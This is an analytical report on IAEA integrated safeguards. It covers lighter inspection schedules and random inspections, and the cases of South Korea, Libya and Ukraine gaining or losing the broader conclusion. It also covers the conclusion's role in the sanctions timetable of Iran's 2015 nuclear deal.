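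Under the older schedules, inspectors checked spent fuel every three months because the Agency assumed that the State already had every undeclared plant it needed, had tested the processes, and had built and tested the other parts of the bomb. Cooley set out this reasoning for the Agency's Department of Safeguards in *Integrated Safeguards*, a few months before the Board saw the plan. The Agency presumably did not believe that most countries had done all this, but with a safeguards agreement alone it could not rule it out, so it planned for the worst case everywhere.

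An additional protocol and a completed evaluation give the Agency grounds to drop that assumption. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the exception in the Agency's glossary, under which longer detection times "may be acceptable" in a State where the Agency has "drawn and maintained" a conclusion that there is no undeclared material or activity. The conclusion must be maintained, so a single good year is not enough.

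The Agency plans its visits around timeliness goals, which set how soon it wants to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. Each goal roughly matches the time a State would need to turn the material into bomb parts. For States with the broader conclusion, Cooley proposed longer goals for two classes of material.

| Material | Goal before | Goal under integrated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
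| Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 1 month | 1 month |
| Fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium | 1 month | 3 months |
| Spent fuel | 3 months | 1 year |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 1 year | 1 year |

The timeliness goal for separated plutonium stays at one month because a State could turn it into bomb parts within weeks, without a reprocessing plant. Cooley allowed for cheaper ways of checking such material, but not for delaying the checks. Low-enriched uranium already had a one-year goal, so any saving there has to come from other changes, such as inspecting a random selection of plants.

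Cooley gives three reasons for choosing a year for spent fuel: the Agency would have more confidence that no hidden plant existed, a year fits the yearly material balance, and the change would save money. None of these is an estimate of how long a State would take to build a reprocessing plant. The paper does not show that a year is a cautious figure, though it may well be.

### A power reactor before and after

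A light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, shuts down periodically so the operator can replace some of the fuel. The used fuel goes into a pond beside the reactor. Cooley describes how inspections would change at such a reactor, with and without mixed-oxide fuel.

| Fuel | Before | Under integrated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium only | Announced inspections every three months, and permanent cameras that record continuously | A yearly check of the whole inventory, temporary cameras during refuelling, a seal on the core between refuellings, and unannounced inspections where they are practical |
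| Some fresh mixed-oxide fuel | Announced inspections every month | The same yearly check, cameras and seal; also seals or cameras on the mixed-oxide fuel from its arrival until it enters the core, with an inspection or a review of transmitted data every three months |

Suppose an operator secretly removes spent fuel from the pond in February, a week after the yearly check. Under the old schedule, inspectors would return by May, and a camera might have recorded the removal. Under the new one, they might not count the fuel again until the following February, unless an unannounced inspection came first.

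Removing the permanent cameras was probably a smaller concession than it sounds. Cooley reports that some surveillance equipment was unreliable, reviewing the recordings took a lot of work, and the results were not always conclusive, so inspectors sometimes had to go back and check. The seal on the core covers the months when nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. The spent fuel in the pond loses more protection, since it has no seal and the cameras are removed after refuelling.

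Canada's CANDU reactors are refuelled while they run, so inspectors cannot seal the core between refuellings. For these reactors, Cooley's plan kept the automatic monitors that record fuel as it leaves the core, along with the seals and cameras at the ponds. It saved effort later, when operators move spent fuel into dry storage, by having them declare the transfers in detail and sending inspectors unannounced to some of them. The Agency would choose at random which research reactors with little nuclear material to check, but it would make extra unannounced visits to the more powerful ones, such as those above 25 megawatts.

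### How random inspections replace scheduled ones

A government that knows the date of the next inspection can move material the day after the inspectors leave, or bring in material from another plant while they are counting. Random inspections make both much riskier. They also let the Agency make fewer visits, though it gives up some certainty.

A single random visit a year has only a 25 per cent chance of falling within any given three months, and three independent random visits would raise that to about 58 per cent. Four evenly spaced, scheduled visits would raise it to 100 per cent. Under the random scheme, a State that removed fuel would have a fair chance of avoiding inspectors for three months, but it could never rule out a visit the next morning. Random visits are therefore better at deterring a government that fears being caught than at guaranteeing that the Agency catches one willing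 to take the risk.

Such visits also work only if the State cannot predict them. Cooley lists three conditions: the Agency must be able to inspect whenever it needs to, inspectors must be able to start work promptly, and the Agency must be able to arrange travel without the State's authorities knowing. The last condition is hard to meet in a country that issues a visa for each trip. According to the IAEA, at the end of 2013, 50 plants in 23 States had arrangements for effective unannounced inspections, and another 46 plants in 13 States had inspections at short notice.

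Japan has tried random inspections on much more sensitive material than spent fuel. Its Tokai site has a reprocessing plant, a plant that converts plutonium solution to powder, and one that makes plutonium fuel. *The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, describes a three-year trial that began there in 2008. Until then, inspectors had dealt with each plant separately. For the trial, Japan and the Agency divided the site into sectors by type of material, so the same kind of plutonium powder, for instance, belonged to one sector even if two plants held it.

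Automatic instruments or resident inspectors measured nearly everything that crossed a sector boundary, and the Agency could review the instruments' data remotely. Operators reported their stock figures every week or month. Inspectors made some 30 to 36 randomly timed visits a year, each to a sector they chose, with about two hours' notice. Because they could check all the material of one kind together, an operator could not easily cover a shortage in one plant by borrowing from another.

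Kikuchi and colleagues warn that if inspectors at a large plutonium plant relied on random inspections alone, without the instruments and frequent reports, they would probably miss both the timeliness goal and the required chance of detection. The Tokai method also suits only some sites. The IAEA reported that in 2018 it went back to plant-by-plant inspection at one Japanese site, after the main transfers between the site's plants had ended.

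### What the lighter inspections save

At Tokai, Japan's own inspectors spent about 30 per cent fewer days on inspections than before. This measured drop overstates the saving in staff time, because two national inspectors had to stand by in case the Agency called a random inspection. Kikuchi and colleagues forecast that the Agency might save about as much, since the two teams inspect together. Their team included staff from the site's operator and from Japan's inspection body, who had reason to want the trial to succeed.

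Canada moved to integrated safeguards in stages. According to CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, the first stage began on 1 January 2007 and covered research reactors and dry storage where fuel is not moved. Transfers of spent fuel to dry storage at the large CANDU stations followed on 1 March. These transfers had taken up a significant share of the Agency's effort under the old rules, and the Agency, the regulator and the plant operators worked for more than two years to agree on a replacement. The saving was probably large, given how much effort the transfers had taken, but CNSC describes it without giving a number of days.

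In 2018, 25 of the 26 European Union members without nuclear weapons were under integrated safeguards, all except Cyprus, which did not have the broader conclusion. Those 25 made up more than a third of the 67 States then under integrated safeguards, so the Agency's figures for the whole group partly reflect the EU.

The IAEA has cited those group figures as evidence of efficiency. In 2014 it said that States under integrated safeguards held 75 per cent of all safeguarded material but accounted for only about half of the safeguards budget. In 2018 they held 78 per cent of the material and accounted for 65 per cent of the days staff spent in the field.

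A comparison with the 45 States that had a safeguards agreement but no protocol shows that these shares are weak evidence. In 2018, the States under integrated safeguards needed less than a quarter as many field days for a given amount of material, but about a third more per plant, roughly 16 days against 12. Both results mostly reflect what the countries own. Large quantities of spent fuel accumulate in a few ponds, so it takes little inspection time per tonne, while Japan's plutonium plants need inspectors for much of the year. To measure the saving properly, the Agency would have to compare the same plants before and after the change. Early estimates of that kind were modest, at around 5 per cent of all inspection days and around 20 per cent at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel.

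The planners aimed for "cost neutrality" and did not promise that total costs would fall. For Cooley, cost neutrality meant keeping safeguards spending near its 1997 level of about 95 million dollars. Savings on inspections would help pay for the extra analysis in Vienna and for visits under additional protocols. Until a State receives the broader conclusion, the Agency has to pay for both the old inspections and the new measures, which gives it a financial reason to finish the evaluation. The Director General told the Board in March 2002 that such decisions should not be based on money and that safeguards had to be "driven primarily by effectiveness".

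In July 2018 the Director General sent the Board a review of the Agency's experience with State-level approaches under integrated safeguards. The early approaches, from 2001 onward, had mostly adapted the old plant-by-plant criteria, with fewer or less intensive checks. In 2014 the Agency began rewriting them around each State's possible paths to a weapon, and the review covered the lessons from that work. The annual report for 2018 describes the review's subject but gives no figures from it for inspection days saved. In 2019 the Agency began its project to make path analyses more consistent, so inconsistent analysis was probably among the problems it had found.

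### What stays the same

Integrated safeguards change how often and how intensively inspectors check declared material, but not what the State may do with it. The State still may not make or acquire nuclear weapons. It must also continue to account for its nuclear material and report changes to the IAEA, and inspectors still verify the accounts. The IAEA wrote in 2014 that material accounting and its verification in the field would "remain at the core" of safeguards.

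States' duties under the additional protocol also continue, including allowing complementary access visits. Of the 183 visits in 2018, 119 took place in States under integrated safeguards. The Agency needs these visits to renew the broader conclusion, and Cooley mentions internal guidelines on how many are enough for the first conclusion and for later years.

No government has to amend a treaty for any of this. The safeguards agreement requires the Agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum that is still effective, so the Agency can reduce them and increase them again later.

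Lighter inspections can mean more paperwork for plant operators. The staff at Tokai had to submit stock figures far more often than conventional accounting required, and produce detailed records quickly whenever inspectors called a random check. Operators accept this because it interrupts production less than the old inspections did.

### Not every State with the conclusion has them

The IAEA starts integrated safeguards in a State only "when the necessary arrangements have been completed", according to its report for 2018. A few States with the broader conclusion have therefore always been waiting for integrated safeguards to start. The 2018 figures below come from that report, the 2021 figures from the peace and disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, and the 2023 and 2024 figures from JAEA.

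| Year | States with the broader conclusion | States under integrated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70 | 65 |
| 2018 | 70 | 67 |
| 2021 | 72 | 69 |
| 2023 | 74 | 70 |
| 2024 | 75 | 71 |

The three States still waiting in 2018 were Jordan, Liechtenstein and Turkey. Jordan's additional protocol had been in force for twenty years by then. Together the three held about one significant quantity of nuclear material and accounted for about 1 per cent of the Agency's safeguards costs, so neither they nor the Agency had much to gain by hurrying.

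Kuwait and Switzerland first came under integrated safeguards in 2018. That year, in Switzerland, which has power reactors and laboratories, the Agency worked out a procedure for unannounced inspections at a laboratory with hot cells, where staff could in principle separate plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors who arrive there without warning need someone to let them in, protect them from radiation and show them the current records, and the State and the operator have to agree to all of this beforehand.

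### If the Agency is wrong about hidden plants

The main objection to integrated safeguards is that one mistake weakens two defences. If the Agency overlooks a hidden reprocessing plant, it will also check spent fuel too rarely to catch the State sending it to that plant. Under the old schedule, spent-fuel inspections did not depend on the search for hidden plants, so they could partly compensate if that search failed.

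A hypothetical example shows when this matters. Suppose that 5 per cent of States have a hidden reprocessing plant, and that each diverts spent fuel and needs three months to process it. Suppose also that inspections every three months would catch 90 per cent of these diversions in time, while one random visit a year would catch 25 per cent.

| Situation | Chance of a hidden plant | Chance of missing the diversion until too late | Both together |
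|---|---|---|---|
| No search for hidden plants, old inspections | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Clean result from a search that finds 90% of hidden plants, lighter inspections | about 0.5% | 75% | about 0.4% |
| Clean result from a search that finds 50% of hidden plants, lighter inspections | about 2.6% | 75% | about 1.9% |

After the good search, the Agency can inspect less and still be slightly safer than before it searched, but lighter inspections after the mediocre one leave it nearly four times worse off. On these assumptions, the search has to find about 87 per cent of hidden plants to make up for the lighter inspections. Without a published figure from the Agency, outsiders cannot tell whether its search of a particular country finds that many.

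One of the Agency's replies is that it reconsiders the broader conclusion every year. If it cannot reaffirm the conclusion, Cooley writes, it can restore the old level of inspections while keeping the measures of the additional protocol. This is a sensible protection against a State whose behaviour changes visibly, but it does nothing about a hidden plant the Agency has never noticed, because the Agency would go on reaffirming the conclusion.

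A better reply is that the yearly count of spent fuel does not depend on the search for hidden plants. Even if the Agency is wrong about those plants, inspectors should find out within about a year that fuel is missing. They might then be too late to stop the first bomb, but the State could not expect to keep the diversion secret, which should deter some governments. Cooley also required the Agency to remain able to re-establish a State's inventory within the old, shorter periods. It could therefore recount the spent fuel within three months, though this helps only if something first makes it suspicious.

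The Agency can also point out that it has not relaxed the timeliness goal for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A State that wanted to build a bomb quickly would prefer these materials, and a mistake about hidden reprocessing or enrichment plants matters much less for them. The added risk mainly involves spent fuel, which is hard to steal unnoticed because it is heavy and so radioactive that workers must handle it behind thick shielding.

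The old schedule was also weaker than the 90 per cent in the example suggests. By the Agency's estimate, a State with everything ready could turn the plutonium in spent fuel into bomb parts in one to three months. If it removed the fuel just after a quarterly inspection and worked at the faster end of that range, it could finish before the inspectors came back. Quarterly visits gave real protection only against a State that was slower or less well prepared, so the Agency gave up less protection than the change from three months to a year suggests.

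These replies make a reasonable case for lighter checks on spent fuel where the Agency has searched hard for hidden plants. They would be more convincing if the Agency required that search to meet a minimum detection probability before reducing inspections.

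## Gaining the finding after a breach, and losing it: South Korea, Libya and Ukraine

Libya and Ukraine both had the broader conclusion for 2018 and had lost it by 2023, although the Agency had not caught either of them cheating in between. South Korea had it for both years, despite having secretly enriched uranium and experimented with extracting plutonium.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

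South Korea ran a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up later that decade under American pressure, according to the Arms Control Association. Its safeguards agreement entered into force in November 1975. Over the next 25 years, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) did several kinds of nuclear work that South Korea failed to report. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes this work.

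| Work | Dates | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide used; a very small product at 0.72% uranium-235, barely above natural uranium |
| Plutonium separation | 1981–1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium irradiated, which produced about 0.7 g of plutonium |
| Conversion to metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal |
| Laser enrichment | January–May 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal used; 200 mg of product, at 10.2% uranium-235 on average and up to 77% |

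In the laser method, an operator heats uranium metal into vapour and tunes lasers so that mainly the uranium-235 atoms absorb the light and become electrically charged. Charged plates then collect those atoms.

The amounts were tiny. The irradiated uranium yielded less than 1/11,000 of a significant quantity of plutonium, and the laser product held only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The experiments mattered more for what the scientists learned. By reaching 77 per cent enrichment, even in a trace of material, they showed that their method could produce highly enriched uranium.

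South Korea had also given the Agency false information. Its inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the irradiated fuel assembly as being in the core of a research reactor in Seoul, although scientists had already dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium. The next year, South Korea reported the assembly as discarded and never irradiated.

### How the Agency found out

The first clue to the plutonium work came in November 1997, when the Agency found two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium in swipe samples from hot cells beside the Seoul reactor. Sampling hot cells was still fairly new, so Agency staff treated the result with caution. They asked South Korea about it in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment. Later samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the Agency asked again. South Korea acknowledged the experiment on 31 March 2004,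 more than six years after the Agency found the first particles and almost 22 years after the experiment took place.

In December 2002 and April 2003 the Agency asked to visit KAERI's laser centre. South Korea refused both times, which it could do because the visits were voluntary. Its additional protocol entered into force in February 2004, and inspectors visited the centre in March, but South Korea did not let them take environmental samples. It still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. On 23 August, when it submitted its first declaration under the protocol, it disclosed laser enrichment experiments that had used nuclear material. The government said it had learned of them only in June, and that nobody above the president of KAERI had authorised them.

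Even this declaration was incomplete. The Agency found some of the conversion work during its own visits, and South Korea reported the chemical enrichment experiment in October only after published information had led the Agency to ask about it.

In November 2004 the Board said the case showed that the additional protocol was useful. That is a reasonable conclusion from the laser work, since South Korea had kept inspectors out until the protocol required it to declare more and let them in. But the plutonium evidence came from samples taken years before the protocol was in force, and a government more determined to hide the laser work might have left it out of the declaration.

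### The Board's mild response

The Board closed its discussion on 26 November 2004 with a statement by its chair (IAEA, 2004). The Board agreed with the Director General that South Korea's failure to report the work was "of serious concern". It also noted that the amounts were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The statement contains no finding of non-compliance and no referral to the UN Security Council. The Japan Times Weekly (2004) called this "relatively mild criticism".

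Others thought it unfair. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compares the case with Iran's, on which the Agency reported in the same week. Both countries had secretly converted uranium, separated plutonium and enriched uranium. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal in its enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8 kilograms of natural uranium in similar ones. Yet the Agency kept investigating Iran, while South Korea escaped "even a slap on the wrist".

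The critics have a good point about the rules. A State must report nuclear material even in amounts below a significant quantity, and South Korea had denied the laser work and misreported the plutonium work. The comparison with Iran is weaker on scale, because Iran had also been building a large centrifuge plant. There was also a practical argument for leniency. Other States were about to submit their first declarations under additional protocols, and a harsh penalty might have persuaded some of them to leave out old experiments. That would justify a mild penalty, but it doesn't explain why the Board avoided calling the failures non-compliance.

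### Why an old breach need not block the conclusion

After the disclosure, the Agency sent inspectors to South Korea three times between August and November 2004. They interviewed scientists, took samples, and sealed the main parts of the dismantled laser equipment along with the solution left over from the plutonium experiment.

Some questions remained open in November. South Korea said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment survived. The Agency could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because the laboratories had been dismantled in 1994. The Agency had verified the remaining 133 kilograms and was still studying the relatively high process losses that South Korea reported. Samples that supposedly came from a Korean coal mine were depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally.

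South Korea appears to have first received the broader conclusion for 2007, about three years after the Board's discussion. By 2018 it was also under integrated safeguards.

The Agency could draw the conclusion because it covers the year just ended. For a State with an old breach, the Agency needs to establish that the secret work has stopped and that the leftover material is under safeguards, and to find no sign of anything else undeclared. It does not need a full account of the material a demolished laboratory once handled, provided the gaps do not suggest that some is still hidden.

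After South Korea confessed, inspectors had scientists to question, equipment to examine and a list of laboratories to revisit, so they could probably notice any new work more easily. A past breach makes a government look more likely to cheat again, but the Agency may know more about a State that has confessed than about one with a clean record and few visits.

### Libya gains the conclusion and loses it

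Libya's breach was much more serious than South Korea's, since its government was trying to build a bomb. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, and the Agency's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance in March 2004. Later that year, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* confirmed that Libya had secretly worked on converting and enriching uranium for many years.

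Fourteen years later, the IAEA listed Libya among the 70 States with the broader conclusion for 2018, and among the 67 under integrated safeguards. Neither a past weapons programme nor a formal finding of non-compliance therefore permanently bars a State from receiving the conclusion. Libya had to abandon the programme, accept an additional protocol and satisfy the evaluation, as any other State must.

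Libya lost the conclusion the following year. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) explains that inspectors had been unable to verify "the actual status of nuclear material previously declared by Libya" at one location, which had "eroded" the Agency's ability to apply safeguards to it. Libya had declared the material under its additional protocol, so it was presumably something outside the full accounting system, such as impure uranium.

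The Agency did not accuse Libya of moving or hiding anything, and it did not say what kept its inspectors away. Davenport (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, thought the likely reason was the country's unstable security. Davenport also found that Libya was the only State on the 2018 list missing from the 2019 list.

The IAEA described this as a "continued" inability, so the problem began before 2019. The Agency had probably been unable to check the material for at least part of 2018 but drew the conclusion anyway, perhaps because it expected to get access later. It then seems to have decided that its last information was too old to rely on.

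The Agency gave its explanation in a footnote to the body of the report, which has restricted distribution. The main list includes Libya without comment among 62 States whose evaluations were open.

### Ukraine keeps the conclusion after losing Crimea

Ukraine first received the broader conclusion in 2010 and came under integrated safeguards in 2012, according to *A Tough Nuclear Choice* (Dover, 2014). In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, where a university in Sevastopol had a small research reactor and a second assembly containing uranium. Ukraine's safeguards agreement covered both, but Ukraine could no longer let inspectors in. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon State, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement that would cover them.

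Dover argued in June 2014 that the Agency should withdraw its conclusion for Ukraine. Inspectors could not reach every declared site, and fighting in eastern Ukraine might cut off more. Some member States already suspected that the Agency used the conclusion to reward political favourites, and doubted that it would ever withdraw it. Dover thought a withdrawal would show them that the conclusion was a technical judgement.

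Dover also recognized that more frequent inspections would take time and money from both the Agency and Ukraine's regulator, and would damage Ukraine's reputation because of something Russia had done. Another option was to use a clause in Ukraine's safeguards agreement for "unusual circumstances" that limit access. Under that clause, the State and the Agency must promptly make other arrangements so that the Agency can still do its job.

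The IAEA did not withdraw the conclusion at that point. In its report for 2018, it noted that it had not carried out one planned check at the Sevastopol reactor and assembly, which held declared nuclear material. It still drew the broader conclusion for Ukraine because it judged that nothing in all the information it had raised a proliferation concern. It gave the same explanation for 2019.

That second decision is hard to reconcile with the Agency's treatment of Libya in the same report. Inspectors had failed to check declared material at one location in each country, but the Agency treated this as a reason to withhold the conclusion only for Libya. There may have been good technical reasons for the difference. Ukraine's material was at a small reactor and consisted of countable items that inspectors had checked before, while the material in Libya may have been easier to move. But the IAEA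 gave no reasons, and a government that already suspected favouritism could have cited the two footnotes as evidence.

### Ukraine loses it

The Agency did not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2020. Ukraine's deputy representative at the United Nations, Yuriy Vitrenko, addressed the loss in a speech there on 17 November, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA has no access to control of nuclear material*. The full text is in the *Statement of the Delegation of Ukraine at the UN General Assembly*. Ukraine said "the one and only reason" was the Russian occupation of Crimea and of parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, and that the decision had nothing to do with any proliferation concern or with safeguards in the areas the government controlled.

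Ukraine had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Agency's own footnotes for the two previous years also support its claim. They don't explain why 2020 was the year the Agency changed its mind, since Russia had already held Sevastopol for almost six years by the start of that year. The simplest explanation is that the Agency's knowledge of the material became less reliable with each further year without a visit. The Agency may also have found an exception for Ukraine harder to defend after just withholding the conclusion from Libya.

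Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 made inspectors' access much worse. Several of Ukraine's five nuclear power plants and other nuclear sites came under direct shelling, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023). The IAEA still carried out inspections, and in its statement for 2023 it reported that it had done enough fieldwork to draw its narrower conclusion, which covers only declared material.

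The EU told the Board that the result for 2025 was the same. Inspectors still could not verify some declared material, although the Agency had found no indications of a proliferation concern. The absence of such indications had been enough for the broader conclusion for 2018 and 2019, but it no longer was by 2025, presumably because inspectors had been unable to check some of the material for so long.

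The narrower conclusion is that declared material remained in peaceful activities, but the Agency cannot check some of the declared material in Ukraine. For Iran in 2025, the Agency limited the same conclusion to plants that the military attacks had not affected. It apparently made no such exception for Ukraine.

### Being cleared of an accusation is not enough

While Ukraine lacked the broader conclusion, Russia accused it of secret nuclear work, and Ukraine invited the Agency to investigate. The Agency found no undeclared nuclear activities, a result that the UK government's *International Atomic Energy Agency report on Ukraine* welcomed.

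This did not restore the conclusion, because a State can be cleared of every allegation against it and still not qualify. Inspectors can answer a specific allegation by visiting the places it names, as long as the government lets them in. To draw the broader conclusion, the Agency has to evaluate the whole country, and it could not reach part of Ukraine.

When the Agency withholds the conclusion, it is not accusing the State of a violation. Libya and Ukraine lost the conclusion because the Agency's checks there had become less likely to reveal a violation. The Agency did not report that either State had become more likely to commit one. Governments may still read the loss as a sign of suspicion, which is probably why Ukraine explained it at the United Nations.

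There is less evidence of how the Agency would treat misconduct by a State that already has the conclusion. Only Libya and Ukraine had the conclusion for 2018 but not for 2023, and both lost it because inspectors lacked the access they needed. The Agency could hardly renew the conclusion for a State where inspectors had found a secret enrichment plant. A few unexplained particles would be a harder case, because the Agency would have to decide how long to wait for an explanation before withholding the conclusion from a State that might be innocent.

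### Out of reach, but still watched

Japan has kept the broader conclusion even though inspectors cannot reach the fuel inside three reactors that were badly damaged in the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. By the end of 2019 the Agency had re-verified about 83 per cent of the nuclear material that was on the site when the accident happened, and the rest was in those three reactors.

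Because inspectors cannot count the fuel in the damaged reactors, the IAEA has instead concentrated on making sure that nobody can remove it without the agency's knowledge. It monitors the reactors with remote cameras and radiation detectors, and inspectors visit often and at short notice.

The Agency reported nothing comparable at the Libyan location or in Sevastopol. This difference probably explains why Japan could keep the conclusion for years after the accident. By comparison, the Agency seems to have been lenient with Ukraine before 2020.

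### Inspections after the loss, and the way back

A State that loses the broader conclusion also loses the basis for lighter inspections, but its inspections may not change immediately. Integrated safeguards were still partly in use in Libya during 2019, the first year for which it did not have the conclusion. Ukraine was still on the IAEA's full list of States under integrated safeguards that year. By 2023 the IAEA listed neither country.

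For Ukraine, which has a large nuclear power industry, this should mean returning to the shorter timeliness goals in wartime, including checks on spent fuel every three months. The shorter goals guard against a hidden plant, but the main places in Ukraine that inspectors cannot search are under Russian control, where Ukraine could hardly run a secret plant. More visits to reactors on the Ukrainian side also would not verify the material in Sevastopol. Consistency is a better argument for applying the rule. If the Agency relaxed it whenever it sympathised with a government, other States would have reason to call the conclusion political.

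Dover urged the Agency to set out clear steps for Ukraine to regain the conclusion. The IAEA has said only that it was working with Libya to resolve the problem at the one location so that it could draw the conclusion again. There seems to be no separate procedure for regaining it. The Agency evaluates the State each year and can restore the conclusion if inspectors can verify the missing material and nothing else is wrong.

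Neither Libya nor Ukraine seems to have regained the conclusion so far. Libya still lacked it for 2023. Since then, the number of States with the conclusion has risen by only one, Morocco, so Libya has probably not regained it. Ukraine lacked it for each year from 2020 to 2023 for which the Agency's or Ukraine's own account is clear, and for 2025.

South Korea could gain the conclusion by handing over records, equipment and material that its own government controlled. Ukraine's government cannot open a laboratory in Sevastopol to inspectors, however willing it is, because Russia controls the city. Russia can therefore keep Ukraine from regaining the conclusion, and any benefit that depends on it, by holding the territory.

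## Iran: the finding as a condition for lifting sanctions

A State that receives the broader conclusion normally gains little beyond fewer inspections. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, however, the conclusion would have ended a UN arms embargo on Iran, unfrozen the assets of listed people and companies, and lifted other sanctions sooner.

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The UN Security Council endorsed it in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015 and said that the deal's terms should not set a precedent for any other state.

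### Two reports from the Agency

In the resolution, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, the Council asked the Director General for two reports. One was to confirm that Iran had carried out a list of steps, such as reducing its enrichment capacity and uranium stock. The other was to confirm the broader conclusion as soon as the Agency reached it.

Inspectors could check the practical steps by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium. The deal took effect on 18 October 2015 (Adoption Day), and the Agency confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the steps. The earlier UN sanctions resolutions ended that day. The EU ended its main economic and financial sanctions, and the United States stopped applying most of its nuclear-related sanctions on foreign companies.

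Iran therefore got most of its economic relief within three months, without any finding about undeclared material. The remaining measures mostly concerned weapons, missiles, nuclear purchases, and named people and organisations. *Annex V*, as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets the timetable for ending them. The main later date, Transition Day, was to come after eight years or when the Director General reported that the Agency had reached the broader conclusion for Iran, "whichever is earlier".

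The table combines that timetable with the UN measures in Annex B of Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015). All dates count from Adoption Day.

| Measure | Fixed end date | Effect of an earlier broader conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Council permission needed to sell Iran tanks, combat aircraft, warships, missiles and other major arms; ban on arms exports from Iran; travel ban on listed people | 18 October 2020 (5 years) | Ends at once |
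| Call on Iran not to work on ballistic missiles designed to be able to carry nuclear weapons; Council permission needed for missile technology; freeze on the assets of listed people and organisations | 18 October 2023 (8 years) | Ends at once |
| Further EU sanctions, and American sanctions that the President had only waived | 18 October 2023 (8 years) | The EU ends its measures, the US government seeks laws to end its own, and Iran seeks to ratify its additional protocol |
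| Council approval needed for most nuclear sales to Iran | 18 October 2025 (10 years) | The seller needs only to give ten working days' notice |
| Everything else in the resolution | 18 October 2025 (10 years) | None |

None of these triggers would have loosened the limits on Iran's nuclear work. For example, Iran was to keep its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kilograms for 15 years, whatever the Agency concluded.

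The deal also required the conclusion only once, although the Agency reconsiders it each year. If Iran had received it in 2020 and lost it in 2021, the arms embargo would not have returned automatically.

To restore sanctions, another party would have had to use a procedure called snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted, or they would all return. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, whereas a veto normally blocks sanctions.

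### What an early finding could have offered Iran

The value of the trigger depended on how soon Iran could expect the conclusion. Iran began applying its additional protocol provisionally in January 2016. Japan had waited about four years for its first conclusion. At the same pace, Iran would have received one for 2019, in the report that reached the Board in mid-2020. That conclusion would have ended the arms embargo about four months early and the missile restrictions and asset freeze a little over three years early. Nuclear suppliers would have stopped needing approval under the system more than five years early.

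Iran had hidden enrichment plants, so expecting it to match Japan's pace was optimistic. The United Arab Emirates waited 12 years for its first conclusion, and Morocco waited nearly 14. If Iran had waited as long as either country, every date in the table would have passed before it received one.

The broader conclusion would have made nuclear purchases easier for Iran. Under the approval system, a working group of the deal's parties could take up to 30 working days to review each proposal, and one objection was enough to hold it up. After the conclusion, a seller would only have had to notify the UN Security Council and wait two weeks.

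The American measures were potentially worth more. Until Transition Day, the United States was suspending its sanctions by presidential waiver, which a later president could stop renewing. If Congress had repealed the laws behind the sanctions, a president would have found it harder to reimpose them. But the US government had promised only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate", and Congress might well have refused.

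### Why the finding never came

In December 2015 the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. The Director General had assessed that Iran made a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and that some work continued afterwards, with no credible signs of any after 2009. Closing the inquiry removed an obstacle to the deal a month before sanctions relief began. But before drawing the broader conclusion, the Agency would still have had to establish that Iran had declared all the nuclear material left over from the weapons work.

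The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. By then Iran had applied the protocol for little more than two years, less time than Japan had needed to obtain the finding. Iran could no longer use the finding to secure the US sanctions relief promised in the deal, and in 2019 it began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, which made it ineligible for the conclusion. It also stopped giving the Agency early designs of new plants and access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

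The order of steps in the deal made it easier for Iran to stop applying the Additional Protocol. Iran did not have to seek ratification until Transition Day, when the other side would also lift sanctions, and until then it was applying the protocol voluntarily. The negotiators knew the risk, because Iran had also applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 and stopped in February 2006.

### The undeclared sites

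In 2019 and 2020, while it still had access under the protocol, the Agency found man-made uranium particles at several places Iran had never declared. In five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board called on Iran to cooperate. Its resolution of 12 June 2025, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, set out the Agency's conclusions.

The Agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. From 2009 to 2018 Iran kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad. The Agency does not know where these items went after they were removed. It also could not account for some of the uranium that scientists had used in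 secret metal-making experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000.

Iran said it had declared everything it was required to. The Board replied that this was inconsistent with the Agency's findings, and accused Iran of cleaning up sites before inspection and failing to give technically credible explanations for the particles.

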